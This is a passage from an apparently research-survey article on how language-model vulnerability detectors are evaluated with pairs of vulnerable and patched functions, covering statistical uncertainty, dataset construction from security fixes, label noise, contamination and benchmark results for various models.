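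A larger set may hold less information than its size suggests. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) uses 2,000 pairs from 364 projects, or about 5.5 per project. If results within a project had a correlation of 0.2, those pairs would provide about as much information as 1,050 independent ones. This estimate is *n* divided by *1 + (m − 1)ρ*, where *n* is the total number of pairs, *m* is the number per project and *ρ* is the correlation. It is too high when a few projects supply most of the pairs.

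Cichoń and Dmitruk ranked seven models on those five benchmarks and on 1,000 pairs from their own pooled set, which gives 36 comparisons between models with adjacent ranks. A paired bootstrap distinguished the two models in three of these comparisons, two of them on the 1,000-pair set. All three gaps were between about 0.05 and 0.08. The six rankings still agreed with one another far more than random orders would, so these benchmarks can distinguish strong models from weak ones, but seldom models with adjacent ranks.

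Comparing every pair of models requires many tests. Seven models, for example, make 21 pairs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies Holm's correction or a similar one to all the comparisons, including those a researcher might prefer not to report.

### Answers that change when nothing else does

Part of the error comes from the model, because most language models choose their words partly at random. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked for each verdict three times and took the majority. To see how much pair-correct would vary with a single answer per verdict, they recalculated it using one of the three answers, picked at random. Its standard deviation was 0.009 to 0.022 on 200 pairs and 0.004 to 0.011 on 1,000. The difference between two models' scores is noisier than a single score, so on 200 pairs random answers alone could produce a gap of 0.03, not counting the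 error from the choice of pairs.

Asking each question several times reduces this part of the error. In Miller's 198-question example, averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Further repeats help less and less because they don't reduce the error from the choice of questions. Miller advises against setting the model's temperature (the amount of randomness in its choice of words) to zero to reduce this error, since that can change the model's behaviour and bias the score.

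Random variation in a model's answers matters even more when a study counts how often a harmless edit changes a verdict. Suppose a model changes its verdict on 8% of reruns of identical code. If a study makes seven harmless variants of each function and counts the function as a failure when any variant changes the verdict, the expected failure rate is 1 − 0.92⁷, or 44%, even if the edits have no effect.

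That figure assumes that every function is equally unstable. At the other extreme, the model's output might be equally likely to be either verdict on 16% of the functions and always the same on the rest. Reruns would still change 8% of verdicts, but only about 16% of the functions would fail at least once. Since the same 8% rerun rate can mean that anywhere from 16% to 44% of functions fail at least once, the safest baseline is to rerun each unedited function seven times and count failures the same way as for the edited variants.

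Studies of code analysis have found widely varying amounts of instability:

- *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran a bug scanner based on a language model ten times on the same version of Pillow, an image library. Of 8,115 suspicious places in the code, 6.3% got the verdict "buggy" in some runs and "false positive" in others.
- *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) repeated 26 prompts ten times in each of several set-ups. On average, 81% of the runs of a prompt gave its most common verdict, and only about 8 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict every time.
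- *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?* (2026) asked models to recognise software tests that pass or fail unpredictably. Between identical runs, 0% to 25% of the answers differed.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, subtract the baseline. They studied models that judge whether an AI agent broke a written safety policy, and reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Their excess flip rate is the share of verdicts that change after rewording minus the share that change on identical reruns. The share that changed after rewording was similar for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, at about 8% and 9%. But GPT-5.4-mini changed 6.8% of its verdicts on reruns and Gemini only 1.1%, so the excess was 1.1 points for GPT-5.4-mini and 7.6 for Gemini. These reruns were at temperature zero, so a baseline is still needed at that setting.

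### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference"

On Cichoń and Dmitruk's 1,000-pair set, the small model Phi-4-mini-instruct got 11.5% of pairs right and reversed 9.4%. The 95% interval for its net score is about −0.7% to 4.9%, which is compatible with guessing but also with the 4.6% that GPT-4 scored on PrimeVul. A test with too few pairs will miss almost any difference, so finding none does not show that a model ignores an edit.

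Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that there is no meaningful difference. The researcher names a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, then tries to show that the true difference is smaller. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference below its negative. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) gives the simplest form of the rule, which is that the whole 90% interval of the paired difference must lie inside the margin. Too little data makes the interval too wide to pass, so, as *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out, a claim of equivalence comes with a sample-size requirement.

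Suppose a researcher renames the variables in 100 flawed functions and sets an equivalence margin of five percentage points. The model stops flagging 12 of the functions and starts flagging 8 others. McNemar's test gives a *p*-value of 0.50, so the change is not significant. But the 90% interval for the loss of recall runs from −3 to 11 points, which exceeds the margin, so the model fails the equivalence test. If there were 1,000 functions and the model stopped flagging 105 and started flagging 95, the interval would be −1 to 3 points, and the model would pass.

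Even then, the model has changed its verdict on a fifth of the functions. Recall stays level because the losses and gains cancel. A claim that a model's answers are invariant to renaming therefore needs an equivalence test on the excess flip rate, which counts changes in both directions. If reruns changed 8% of verdicts, this model's excess would be 12 percentage points, far outside the margin.

The choice of equivalence margin can change the conclusion, so researchers should fix it before seeing the data. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* compared ten pairs of model designs and found five equivalent at a margin of 0.02, but all ten at 0.03. A statistically significant difference can still fall within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026), which uses puzzles in English and Korean, found a significant gap between the two languages for four models, but none of these gaps exceeded 4.8 points, and its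 margin was ten.

### Missing verdicts, answer extraction and output limits

Each pair needs two verdicts, but a model's output sometimes contains no readable answer. If a fifth of answers were unreadable at random, more than a third of the pairs would be incomplete. Lu and Lagaisse report a "valid-only" score that drops incomplete pairs, which can make a model that fails to answer the hard cases look better than it is. They also report a "conservative" score that counts incomplete pairs as wrong, which mixes poor judgement with poor formatting. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of how models that audit code respond to warnings from other tools, counts a missing verdict as neither "safe" nor "vulnerable".

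How a study counts unreadable answers can matter more than the effect it is measuring. Weng and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash often returned unreadable answers after a rewording. Counting each of those as a changed verdict raised its excess flip rate from 7.6% to 26.6%, and they published both figures.

How researchers read the answers can matter too. Cichoń and Dmitruk required a first line with a fixed wording and extracted the verdict with a simple program, known as a parse. They then gave the full outputs of all 68 models to three other language models, which acted as judges and reported what each analysis concluded. Switching from the parse to a judge changed pair-correct by a median of only 0.001, but the changes for individual models ranged from −0.11 to +0.17. Several things caused the large ones:

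- **Contradictory output.** A version of gpt-oss-20b with its tendency to refuse requests removed wrote "vulnerable" for both variants in 99% of pairs, though its explanations often concluded otherwise. Its pair-correct rose from 0.006 under the parse to between 0.16 and 0.18 under the judges.
- **A biased judge.** One judge, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes read "not vulnerable" as "vulnerable", mostly on repaired functions. That turned correct pairs into both-flagged ones and cut GPT-5.2's pair-correct from 0.111 to 0.064.
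- **Unexpected formatting.** Ministral-3-8B often put its verdict in bold type, which the parse missed for 14% of functions. A more tolerant parse raised its pair-correct from 0.083 to 0.114.

A judge can also assign an answer to an output that contains none. Grok 4.3, used as a judge, returned "not vulnerable" for all 86 empty outputs. For VulnLLM-R-7B, which often ignored the required format, pair-correct is 7.3% if incomplete pairs count as wrong, 8.8% if they are left out, and about 12% with a judge.

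Missing verdicts often come from a limit on output length, which can cut off a model's reasoning before it reaches a conclusion. PrimeVul's released settings allow 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) for step-by-step reasoning. At that limit, GPT-5.2 gave no verdict in 19.3% of its answers, compared with 0.6% at 4,096 tokens and none at 32,768. DeepSeek-R1 still gave no verdict in 11% of its answers at 4,096 tokens.

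Cichoń and Dmitruk tested GPT-5.2 on 90 pairs at the shortest and longest token limits. It got six pairs right at 1,024 tokens and eight at 32,768, a gain in pair-correct of 0.022 (95% interval −0.022 to +0.067). The interval includes zero, but it also includes effects larger than most gaps between neighbouring models, so 90 pairs are too few to show that the shorter limit does not lower the score.

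## Building pairs from security fixes

Pair-correct and the net score are valid only if the positive variant has the flaw and the negative variant does not. For pairs from real projects, usually nobody has checked this directly. The labels come from a commit that a developer described as a security fix, and from rules for deciding which of the changed functions had the flaw.

### From commits to pairs

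Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul in six steps.

1. They merged the security-related commits from four older datasets (BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul), along with the functions those commits changed. They left out Devign, a popular dataset also distributed as part of CodeXGLUE, because many of its commits had nothing to do with security.
2. They stripped the spaces, tabs and line breaks from each function and computed a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for identical text. If a function had the same hash before and after a commit, only its layout had changed, so they dropped it. They also dropped any function whose hash was already in the collection.
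3. They labelled functions as vulnerable by two rules. Under the only-function rule, a function is vulnerable if a security-related commit changed that function and no other. Under the description rule, it is vulnerable if the CVE's entry in the National Vulnerability Database names it, or names its file and the commit changed no other function in that file.
4. They labelled the repaired versions, and the unchanged functions in the same commits, as harmless. Commits in which no function met either rule dropped out. This left 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 harmless functions.
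5. They matched vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and kept the pairs that shared at least 80% of their text. About 79% of the vulnerable functions ended up in a pair, which gives 5,480 pairs. Some had no partner because the patch deleted the function.
6. They sorted everything by commit date. The oldest 80% became training data, the next 10% validation data and the most recent 10% the test set, with all functions from one commit in the same part. The pairs divide into 4,354, 562 and 564.

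Cichoń and Dmitruk counted only 435 test pairs. Other studies they cite also use that number, so the released files may contain fewer pairs than the paper reports.

Suppose a commit adds the length check to `store_name` and also makes `save` return an error code. The older datasets would label the previous versions of both functions vulnerable, although nothing was wrong with `save`. PrimeVul's only-function rule applies to neither, because the commit changed two functions. If the database entry reads "buffer overflow in store_name", the description rule labels that function alone. If it reads only "buffer overflow when handling long names", PrimeVul excludes the commit.

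These rules improve accuracy but reduce coverage. They favour flaws that a developer could repair inside one function, and the 80% threshold favours short repairs. Short repairs suit a test for shortcuts because they leave fewer incidental differences between the variants, but results on PrimeVul may not hold for flaws that required a redesign.

### Changes that are not the fix

The most common problem is a positive variant that never had a flaw. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, sampled 70 functions labelled vulnerable from each of four datasets. Two of the researchers read the commit and the whole function, then judged whether the changed lines were related to the reported vulnerability. They accepted 80% of the labels in Devign, 54% in BigVul and 29% in D2A, whose labels come from static analysis warnings. They found no errors in Juliet,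 a synthetic set whose programs contain flaws by design.

The wrong labels in BigVul had three causes:

- In 47% of cases, the dataset builders had linked the vulnerability to a commit that did not fix it. Many of these were in Chromium, which accounts for 36% of BigVul's vulnerable functions.
- In 28%, the commit did fix the vulnerability, but this function changed only to accommodate the fix. One Chromium commit, for example, also replaced some harmless `false` values with null pointers to avoid confusion.
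- In 25%, the change was irrelevant, such as a change of style or a reorganisation of the code. An example from FFmpeg, a video library, replaces a constant with a macro of the same value.

In each case, the dataset contains two versions of a function that are equally safe from the reported flaw, but one is labelled vulnerable.

Ding and colleagues ran a stricter audit on 50 vulnerable functions per source, with three annotators and a majority vote for every source except SVEN. SVEN is a smaller set of 1,606 functions that its builders had already labelled by hand.

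| Source of the functions | Flaw is in the function | Flaw spread over several functions | Changed only for consistency | Unrelated to security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 94% | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| PrimeVul, description rule | 92% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| PrimeVul, only-function rule | 86% | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 10% | 14% | 40% |
| Devign | 24% | 18% | 0% | 58% |

Fifty functions give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval is about 74% to 93% for the only-function rule and 24% to 50% for VulnPatchPairs. The audit is therefore too small to rank PrimeVul against SVEN, but it is strong evidence that VulnPatchPairs is much noisier than either.

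The two audits disagree sharply about Devign, at 80% and 24%. Part of the gap comes from differences in care. Ding and colleagues found commits with messages such as "remove ad-hoc leak checking code", which earlier annotators had probably taken for security fixes because of the wording. The rest comes from different definitions of a vulnerable function. In one FFmpeg commit, `wma_decode_init` calls a vulnerable function, `init_vlc`. Croft and colleagues count the caller as vulnerable too, and they give ambiguous cases the benefit of the doubt. Ding and colleagues count a function as vulnerable only if it is a security risk by itself.

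The stricter definition is the right one when a model sees one function at a time. If the only change to a caller is a new argument, even an expert couldn't tell from the two versions which one is dangerous. An even stricter test would require the function's own code to be enough to establish the flaw, and none of the 300 functions that Risse, Liu and Böhme examined met that requirement.

### How wrong labels limit the score

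Let *q* be the share of positive variants that really have a flaw, and suppose that the other positive variants and all the negative ones are sound. A perfect detector flags the flawed functions and clears the rest. It gets a share *q* of the pairs right and clears both variants in the remaining *1 − q*, so:

- *pair-correct = net score = q*
- *accuracy = (1 + q)/2*
- *F1 = 2q/(1 + q)*

| Labels | *q* | Pair-correct of a perfect detector | Accuracy | F1 |
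|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnPatchPairs | 0.36 | 36% | 68% | 0.53 |
| PrimeVul, only-function rule | 0.86 | 86% | 93% | 0.92 |
| PrimeVul, description rule | 0.92 | 92% | 96% | 0.96 |

On VulnPatchPairs, a perfect detector would have a lower F1 than a model that flags everything, which gets 0.67.

A flawed model can have a pair-correct score above *q*. For example, a commit may add a redundant check to a function that was already safe. A model that labels functions with checks as safe and functions without them as vulnerable would be scored as correct on this pair, although both versions are safe. A pair-correct score well above *q* therefore suggests that the model has learned to recognise patched code rather than flaws.

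The net score is easier to correct for label noise. It is an average over the two groups of pairs:

*net score = q × (net score on flawed pairs) + (1 − q) × (net score on sound pairs)*

If the model has no preference between two sound versions, the last term is zero, and dividing the published net score by *q* gives the score on the pairs with a real flaw. With *q* at 0.89, midway between the values for PrimeVul's two rules, GPT-4's net score rises from 4.6% to 5.2%, so label noise accounts for very little of its poor result. A net score of 4.6% on VulnPatchPairs would become 12.8%, but this much larger correction is also highly uncertain because *q* is.

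Wrong labels also harm training. Croft and colleagues trained the LineVul detector on each dataset and tested it on their hand-checked functions. Scoring it against the corrected labels instead of the original ones lowered its precision by 29% for Devign, 50% for BigVul and 80% for D2A, because the detector had learned to flag the kinds of harmless code that were mislabeled as vulnerable in its training data.

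### Flaws that remain after the patch

Both audits checked only the positive variants. Checking the negative ones is harder, because reading a function cannot prove that it has no flaws. The patch may be incomplete or introduce a new flaw, or the function may have a second flaw that nobody has noticed.

Croft and colleagues found signs of all three. Some datasets contain successive versions of a function, all labelled vulnerable, which suggests that an update failed to remove the flaw or added another. In BigVul, a few identical functions appear under both labels. The dataset's builders labelled every function that a commit left unchanged as harmless, but developers later found vulnerabilities in some of them. These contradictions affect only about 0.1% of BigVul, but they include only the hidden flaws that someone eventually reported. In an earlier dataset, Croft and other researchers had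 found at least twice as many hidden vulnerabilities as known ones.

If a share *r* of all pairs have a flaw in both variants, a perfect detector flags both variants in those pairs, and its pair-correct falls from *q* to *q − r*. Some of the pairs counted against a model because it flagged both variants may therefore be correct answers. Asking about a specific weakness reduces the problem, because unrelated flaws then do not change the right answer. Zibaeirad and Vieira do this in some of their tests, with hints such as "Check for CWE-416 Use After Free" (using memory after the program has released it). A hint does not help if the patch failed to remove the named flaw.

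### Copies in the training data

A fine-tuned model can also get a pair right because it has seen the same code in training. Ding and colleagues searched the training data of five datasets for exact copies of vulnerable test functions, ignoring layout. They found copies of 18.9% of these functions in CVEfixes, 12.7% in BigVul, 3.3% in DiverseVul, 0.6% in Devign and none in PrimeVul. DiverseVul had also been deduplicated by hash, but without stripping the whitespace first, so one extra space was enough to hide a copy.

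Splitting the data at random can separate a pair, putting the repaired version of a function in the training set, labelled harmless, and the vulnerable version in the test set. A model that has memorized the repaired version will then tend to label the vulnerable one harmless too. PrimeVul avoids this by keeping all functions from a commit in the same set. It also splits commits by date, so that a model doesn't train on fixes later than those in its test set.

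Neither measure catches near-copies. If a project's functions `store_name` and `store_title` differ only in name, they have different hashes, and a developer may repair one a year after the other. Croft and colleagues therefore used a looser definition of a duplicate, which allows for renamed variables and a few changed statements. By that definition, 17% of the functions in BigVul, 10% in Devign and 98% in D2A had a duplicate. D2A includes both FFmpeg and Libav, a project that began as a copy of FFmpeg, and it often lists the same function many times.

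They then removed the test functions that were duplicated in the training set. LineVul's score, a correlation between its answers and the labels, fell by 82% on D2A and 14% on Devign but did not change on BigVul. Duplication is therefore not always harmful, but nobody can predict when it will be.

The two variants of a pair are near-duplicates of each other, so a near-duplicate filter could remove one of them and break the pair. Croft and colleagues compared only functions with the same label, which leaves the pairs intact. For a paired benchmark, it would make sense to compare each test pair with the training pairs and drop the whole test pair if its code closely matches a training pair.

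### Fixes beyond the model's input limit

Some pairs have correct labels and no copies but still cannot test the model, because it never receives the part of the function that changed. CodeBERT and similar small models read only about the first 510 tokens of a function. Bian and colleagues found that, among PrimeVul's training functions with more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes were entirely beyond that limit. In those cases, the model receives the same input for both variants. It therefore gives them the same verdict, so the pair cannot be correct, and the same vulnerability score, which counts as half a success in PairRank.

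To measure the effect, Bian and colleagues compared two versions of their detector on test pairs whose fix lay entirely beyond the limit. The version that read only the beginning of the function ranked 48% of these pairs correctly, close to the 50% that ties would give. The other version split the whole function into overlapping windows of up to 128 tokens and ranked 63% correctly. A window of this size is long enough to hold 97.9% of the separate blocks of code that fixes change.

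If truncation makes a share *t* of pairs look identical to a model, its pair-correct score cannot exceed *1 − t*. With 30% of pairs truncated this way and accurate labels for 90% of the rest, even a perfect detector would score only 63%. Long functions are common in some benchmarks. Only 31% of the older Linux kernel samples that Zibaeirad and Vieira collected fit into 512 tokens, and they ran CodeBERT-style detectors only on the samples that fit.

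Current language models accept far longer inputs, so this problem mostly affects small fine-tuned models. Researchers can easily check for it by cutting both variants at the model's input limit and reporting how many pairs become identical.

### How other fix-pair sets differ

Risse and Böhme made VulnPatchPairs by taking vulnerable functions from Devign and adding their patched versions, which gave 26,200 C functions, or about 13,100 pairs. The 1,146 pairs that Cichoń and Dmitruk counted are probably its test portion. The set is large but inherits Devign's labels. Devign searched commit messages for security-related keywords and had people check the commits, but then labelled every function in an accepted commit as vulnerable.

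PairVul takes its pairs from security fixes in the Linux kernel. As in PrimeVul, the two members of each pair have similar text. Using a single project makes the type of code more uniform, which removes some cues, but it also means that PairVul tests models only on kernel code.

Yildiz, Teo and colleagues built JitVul, presented in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, from 879 CVEs drawn at random from PrimeVul, with at most ten for each of 91 kinds of weakness. They linked each function to the commit that fixed it and the one that introduced the flaw, so that a model can look up the function's callers and callees in the rest of the project. They approximated the introducing commit by tracing the project's history back to the commit that gave the function its vulnerable text.

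This approximation can be wrong. Suppose a developer wrote `store_name` in 2015, when every caller limited `len` to 64. In 2019 someone added a caller without a limit, and in 2020 a fix added the check. JitVul's method would pair the unchecked function with the project as of 2015, when the function was safe. The negative variant would come with the project as of 2020, so the two variants would also differ by five years of other changes to the project. A model that reads the surrounding code could use any of those changes to tell the variants apart.

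### Pairs confirmed by running the code

All the sets described so far rely on a developer's statement that a commit fixed a vulnerability. *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it did. It starts from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs open-source programs on huge numbers of generated inputs and records the ones that cause a crash. For each recorded crash, the system rebuilds the vulnerable version of the program with the library versions from that time and checks that the input still crashes it. It then rebuilds the fixed version and checks that the same input doesn't crash it. So far, 6,138 vulnerabilities in 311 projects have passed both checks.

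The next step is to find the commit that fixed the bug. OSS-Fuzz usually checks only once a day whether a crash still occurs, so its records give a range of commits that contains the fix. In one case from ImageMagick, an image-processing program, the commit at which OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix had only edited the changelog. The fix was among 14 commits that touched 83 files. ARVO searches such a range by bisection, testing a commit near the middle to see which half contains the fix, then repeating the process on that half. Mei and colleagues report that 89.4% of the patches found this way are correct.

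Most datasets are built without recompiling old software, partly because doing so is difficult. According to Mei and colleagues, an earlier team spent more than 3,600 hours reproducing 368 vulnerabilities by hand. Recompiling also exposes errors in the records. More than 300 flaws that OSS-Fuzz listed as fixed still crashed the latest version of the program.

Cichoń and Dmitruk extracted 1,408 function pairs from ARVO and reproduced another 133 themselves, for a total of 1,541 execution-verified pairs. These have much better evidence behind them than a commit message, but the evidence has limits:

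- The test uses one input. If the recorded message is 1,000 bytes long, adding `if (len > 640) return;` to `store_name` stops the crash, but a 200-byte message still overflows the buffer.
- The crash is a property of the whole program. If the fixing commit changed five functions, running the program does not show which of them had the flaw, so anyone who extracts single functions still needs a rule like PrimeVul's.
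- ARVO keeps separate entries for crashes that have different inputs but the same fix, so pairs from it can repeat or overlap.
- Only flaws that cause a crash qualify. In C and C++ these are mostly memory errors, so a missing permission check, for example, would not appear.

| Set | Source | Evidence for the label | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnPatchPairs | Devign | Keyword search and a human check of the commit | About 13,100 pairs |
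| PairVul | Linux kernel | Security-fix commit | 578 test pairs |
| PrimeVul | Four older datasets | Only-function rule or description rule | 5,480 pairs |
| JitVul | PrimeVul | PrimeVul's label, with an estimated introducing commit | 879 pairs |
| Pairs from ARVO | OSS-Fuzz | A crash before the fix and none after it | 1,408 pairs |

### Models that may already know the fix

PrimeVul's date split keeps later fixes out of the fine-tuning data, but not out of a language model's pretraining data. Most large models have trained on public code, and the fixes and their CVE descriptions are public, so a model may have already trained on them, a problem usually called contamination. Cichoń and Dmitruk note that they cannot rule it out, because ARVO and four of the five published benchmarks they used are older than every model they tested.

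Pairs offer some protection against memorisation. A model that has memorised only that a function was once vulnerable will tend to flag both variants. To label both variants correctly from memory, it must also have memorised which one came before the fix.

Zibaeirad and Vieira designed the CWE-Trace benchmark to measure the effect. It has 417 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from the Linux kernel, each for a different CVE. Two reviewers checked the samples by hand, removed changes unrelated to security and kept functions together when a flaw involved several of them. 314 of the pairs date from 2024 or earlier. The other 103 have CVEs from 2025, later than the training data of most of the models tested.

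Models did no better on the older pairs, where any benefit from memory should have appeared. Eight models without fine-tuning averaged 44.3% accuracy on the older code and 44.7% on the newer code, with missing verdicts counted as errors. Zibaeirad and Vieira also fine-tuned three models on existing datasets that together include about 60% of the older CVEs. These models gained no consistent advantage on the CVEs they had seen. Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on LineVul's training data, improved by 33.2 points on the CVEs it had seen and by 36.0 points on the others, mainly because it began to give verdicts at all.

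Their explanation is that functions can share a CVE number without being the vulnerable function. Datasets that label whole commits attach the number to many functions, about 51 labelled safe for each one labelled vulnerable. In MegaVul, another large dataset, the number was often attached to functions in a different part of the kernel. For all eight overlapping CVEs they checked in LineVul's data, the vulnerable function appeared only in the part held back from training. About 31% of the overlapping samples were also labelled with the wrong kind of weakness, although that matters little for a yes-or-no verdict.

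This account is plausible, but Zibaeirad and Vieira overstate it when they estimate that 84% of the 281 overlapping samples had no usable signal. They count 88 samples with the wrong kind of weakness and 49 from LineVul's data. Even if no sample is in both groups, the total is 137, or 49% of the 281.

Differences other than age also weaken the comparison between older and newer code. The newer samples are shorter, averaging about 61 lines compared with 109, and a larger share of them involve handling memory and other resources. If these differences make the newer samples easier, they could hide a benefit from having memorized the older ones. With only 103 recent pairs, the comparison could also miss a small benefit. The result is good evidence against a large effect of contamination on these models, but a stronger model that has memorized individual patches could still benefit from contamination.

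## How models score on fix pairs, with and without the surrounding code

Fix pairs became a standard test after two studies found that detectors with good scores on ordinary test sets could barely tell a vulnerable function from its repaired version. Newer models do somewhat better, but they still give both versions the same answer most of the time. They may be relying on shortcuts, or a single function may not contain enough information to determine whether it is vulnerable. Several studies have tested the second explanation by giving models more of the surrounding code.

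### The results that made the test known

Risse and Böhme tested whether a detector that does well on an ordinary test set can also tell vulnerable functions from their patches. Their Algorithm 2 trains each detector twice, once on ordinary data and once on fix pairs, and tests both copies on both kinds of data. The ordinary data came from Devign, whose harmless functions come from commits that fixed no vulnerability. The fix pairs came from VulnPatchPairs, which reuses Devign's vulnerable functions. They applied the procedure to six fine-tuned language models, five of them from Devign's public leaderboard. The table gives each model's accuracy.

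| Detector | Trained and tested on ordinary data | Trained on ordinary data, tested on pairs | Trained and tested on pairs | Trained on pairs, tested on ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniXcoder | 69.3% | 41.4% | 61.6% | 54.6% |
| CoTexT | 67.3% | 50.3% | 60.7% | 57.5% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.5% | 34.2% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| CodeBERT | 65.1% | 29.4% | 57.1% | 54.8% |
| VulBERTa | 63.9% | 52.7% | 60.2% | 56.4% |
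| PLBart | 63.3% | 52.4% | 59.8% | 57.2% |
| Average | 65.7% | 43.4% | 59.8% | 55.9% |

None of the six detectors trained on ordinary data beat the 50% expected from ignoring the patch by more than 2.7 points.

Three detectors scored well below 50%, which is harder to explain. CodeBERT's 29.4% is equivalent to a net score of −41%, so it must have responded strongly, and in the wrong direction, to some difference between the two versions. Reversing all its answers would give 70.6% accuracy. Yet no detector scored above 61.6% after training on pairs, even though it could have learned to use the same difference. The very low scores may come from a quirk in the data or the processing, and they are weak evidence that detectors systematically rate vulnerable code as safer than the fixed version.

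Training on pairs raised the average accuracy on pairs to 59.8%. Wrong labels limit how high that accuracy can go. Risse and Böhme checked 100 of the functions that Devign labels vulnerable and confirmed 68, which would cap a perfect detector's accuracy on the pairs at about 84%. PrimeVul's creators confirmed only 36% in a stricter audit, which would lower the cap to 68%. On ordinary data, the detectors trained on pairs averaged only 55.9%, while answering "harmless" every time would score about 54%, so what they had learned about patches barely helped them separate vulnerable functions from unrelated ones.

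The PrimeVul paper reported a similar contrast in 2024, with larger models and cleaner data. It evaluated five fine-tuned open models with between 60 million and 7 billion parameters. StarCoder2, one of the two largest, had an F1 of 68.26% when trained and tested on BigVul, but the same trained model scored only 3.09% on PrimeVul. A copy trained on PrimeVul reached 18.05%. That copy labelled both versions correctly in 2.30% of PrimeVul's pairs, swapped the labels in 1.24% and labelled both versions safe in 88.30%.

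The pair-correct score is low partly because the model seldom flags anything. PrimeVul has about 32 harmless functions for each vulnerable one, and StarCoder2 trained on it flagged only about 10% of the functions in the pairs. Training UniXcoder with a heavier penalty for missed vulnerabilities, to correct for this imbalance, raised the share of pairs in which it flagged both versions from 12% to between 18% and 26%. But with the false alarm rate held at 0.5% or less, UniXcoder still missed about 90% of the vulnerable functions.

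The copy of StarCoder2 trained on BigVul got 35.23% of BigVul's pairs right and reversed only 2.18%, a net score of 33%. It got just 0.89% of PrimeVul's pairs right. Some of the code in BigVul's test set also appears in its training set, which probably explains part of the gap.

### A test of 68 models

Cichoń and Dmitruk published a much broader comparison in September 2026. They tested seven models through the developers' or hosts' APIs on six sets of pairs: PrimeVul, VulnPatchPairs, PairVul, JitVul, SecLLMHolmes and a pooled set of their own. They tested another 61 open models, with 1.5 to 36 billion parameters, only on the pooled set. Every model received the same prompt, which showed one function without surrounding code and asked for a verdict followed by a short justification.

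The pooled set has 5,705 pairs from PrimeVul, ARVO and a new collection of CVE fixes. Cichoń and Dmitruk drew 1,000 of them for the comparison, rotating through the projects so that a few large ones would not dominate the sample. Half of the 1,000 pairs have a flaw that was confirmed by running the code. The table shows the seven API models' results on these pairs alongside their net scores on 200 PrimeVul pairs. The column "Right when verdicts differ" is calculated from the published shares.

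| Model | P-C | P-V | P-B | P-R | Net score | Right when verdicts differ | Net score on PrimeVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7% | 87% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8% | 90% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.3% | 67.0% | 10.0% | 4.7% | 12.6% | 79% | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5% | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2% | 85% | 7% |
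| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8% | 75% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 2.6% | 59% | −3% |

Across all six sets, the seven models got between 6% and 25% of pairs right. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the two versions different verdicts in only a fifth of the pooled pairs, but it was right in 90% of those pairs. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, got more pairs right because it gave different verdicts more often, but it was wrong in about a third of those pairs.

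On PrimeVul, the seven models can be roughly compared with GPT-4, which had a net score of 4.6% in 2024. Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 14%, and the other five scored between −3% and 7%. Only the two higher scores suggest clear progress, because the prompts differed and, with 200 pairs, the uncertainty is around five or six points either way. More capable models released by the end of 2026 may do better than any of the seven.

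All seven API models had net scores reliably above zero on the pooled set, as did 23 of the 61 open models. One open model scored reliably below zero, which could easily be chance among so many tests. The 95% intervals for the other 37 included zero. Those intervals extend at most about four points either side, so the 37 models could have a slight ability to recognise the repaired version, but not a useful one.

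The best open models were Qwen3.6-27B and a variant of it modified not to refuse requests, with net scores of 21% and 22%, which matched Grok 4.3's. Within the Qwen3 family, the net score rose with size from 3% for Qwen3-1.7B to 14% for Qwen3-14B, though a 30-billion-parameter version with a different design scored 11%. Specialised training did not help much. The seven models tuned for security work all scored between −3% and 4%.

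### Why both versions so often get the same answer

Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of the 68 models gave both versions of a function the same verdict more often than they would if the two verdicts were independent. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, flagged 71.0% of the positive variants and 55.2% of the negative ones. If its two verdicts on each pair were independent, it would flag both versions in 39% of the pairs (0.710 × 0.552) and clear both in 13%. It actually flagged both in 53% and cleared both in 27%.

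They tested this with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a relationship at least as strong as the observed one if the verdicts were independent. They also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of verdicts agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.08 to 0.74 across the 64 models and was 0.59 for Claude Opus 4.8. Three of the other four models flagged practically every function, which leaves almost no variation to test.

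The result rules out random guessing as an explanation for the low scores, because a model that guessed at random on each function would show no such agreement. These models respond to features of the code, but mostly to features that both versions share.

Cichoń and Dmitruk go further and write that verdicts "are determined by the text common to both sides". That is too strong for the 30 models with positive net scores, whose verdicts also depend partly on the patch. Some matching verdicts are also unavoidable when an imperfect judge reads two nearly identical texts. A human reviewer, for example, might be suspicious of an unusually complicated function both before and after the repair.

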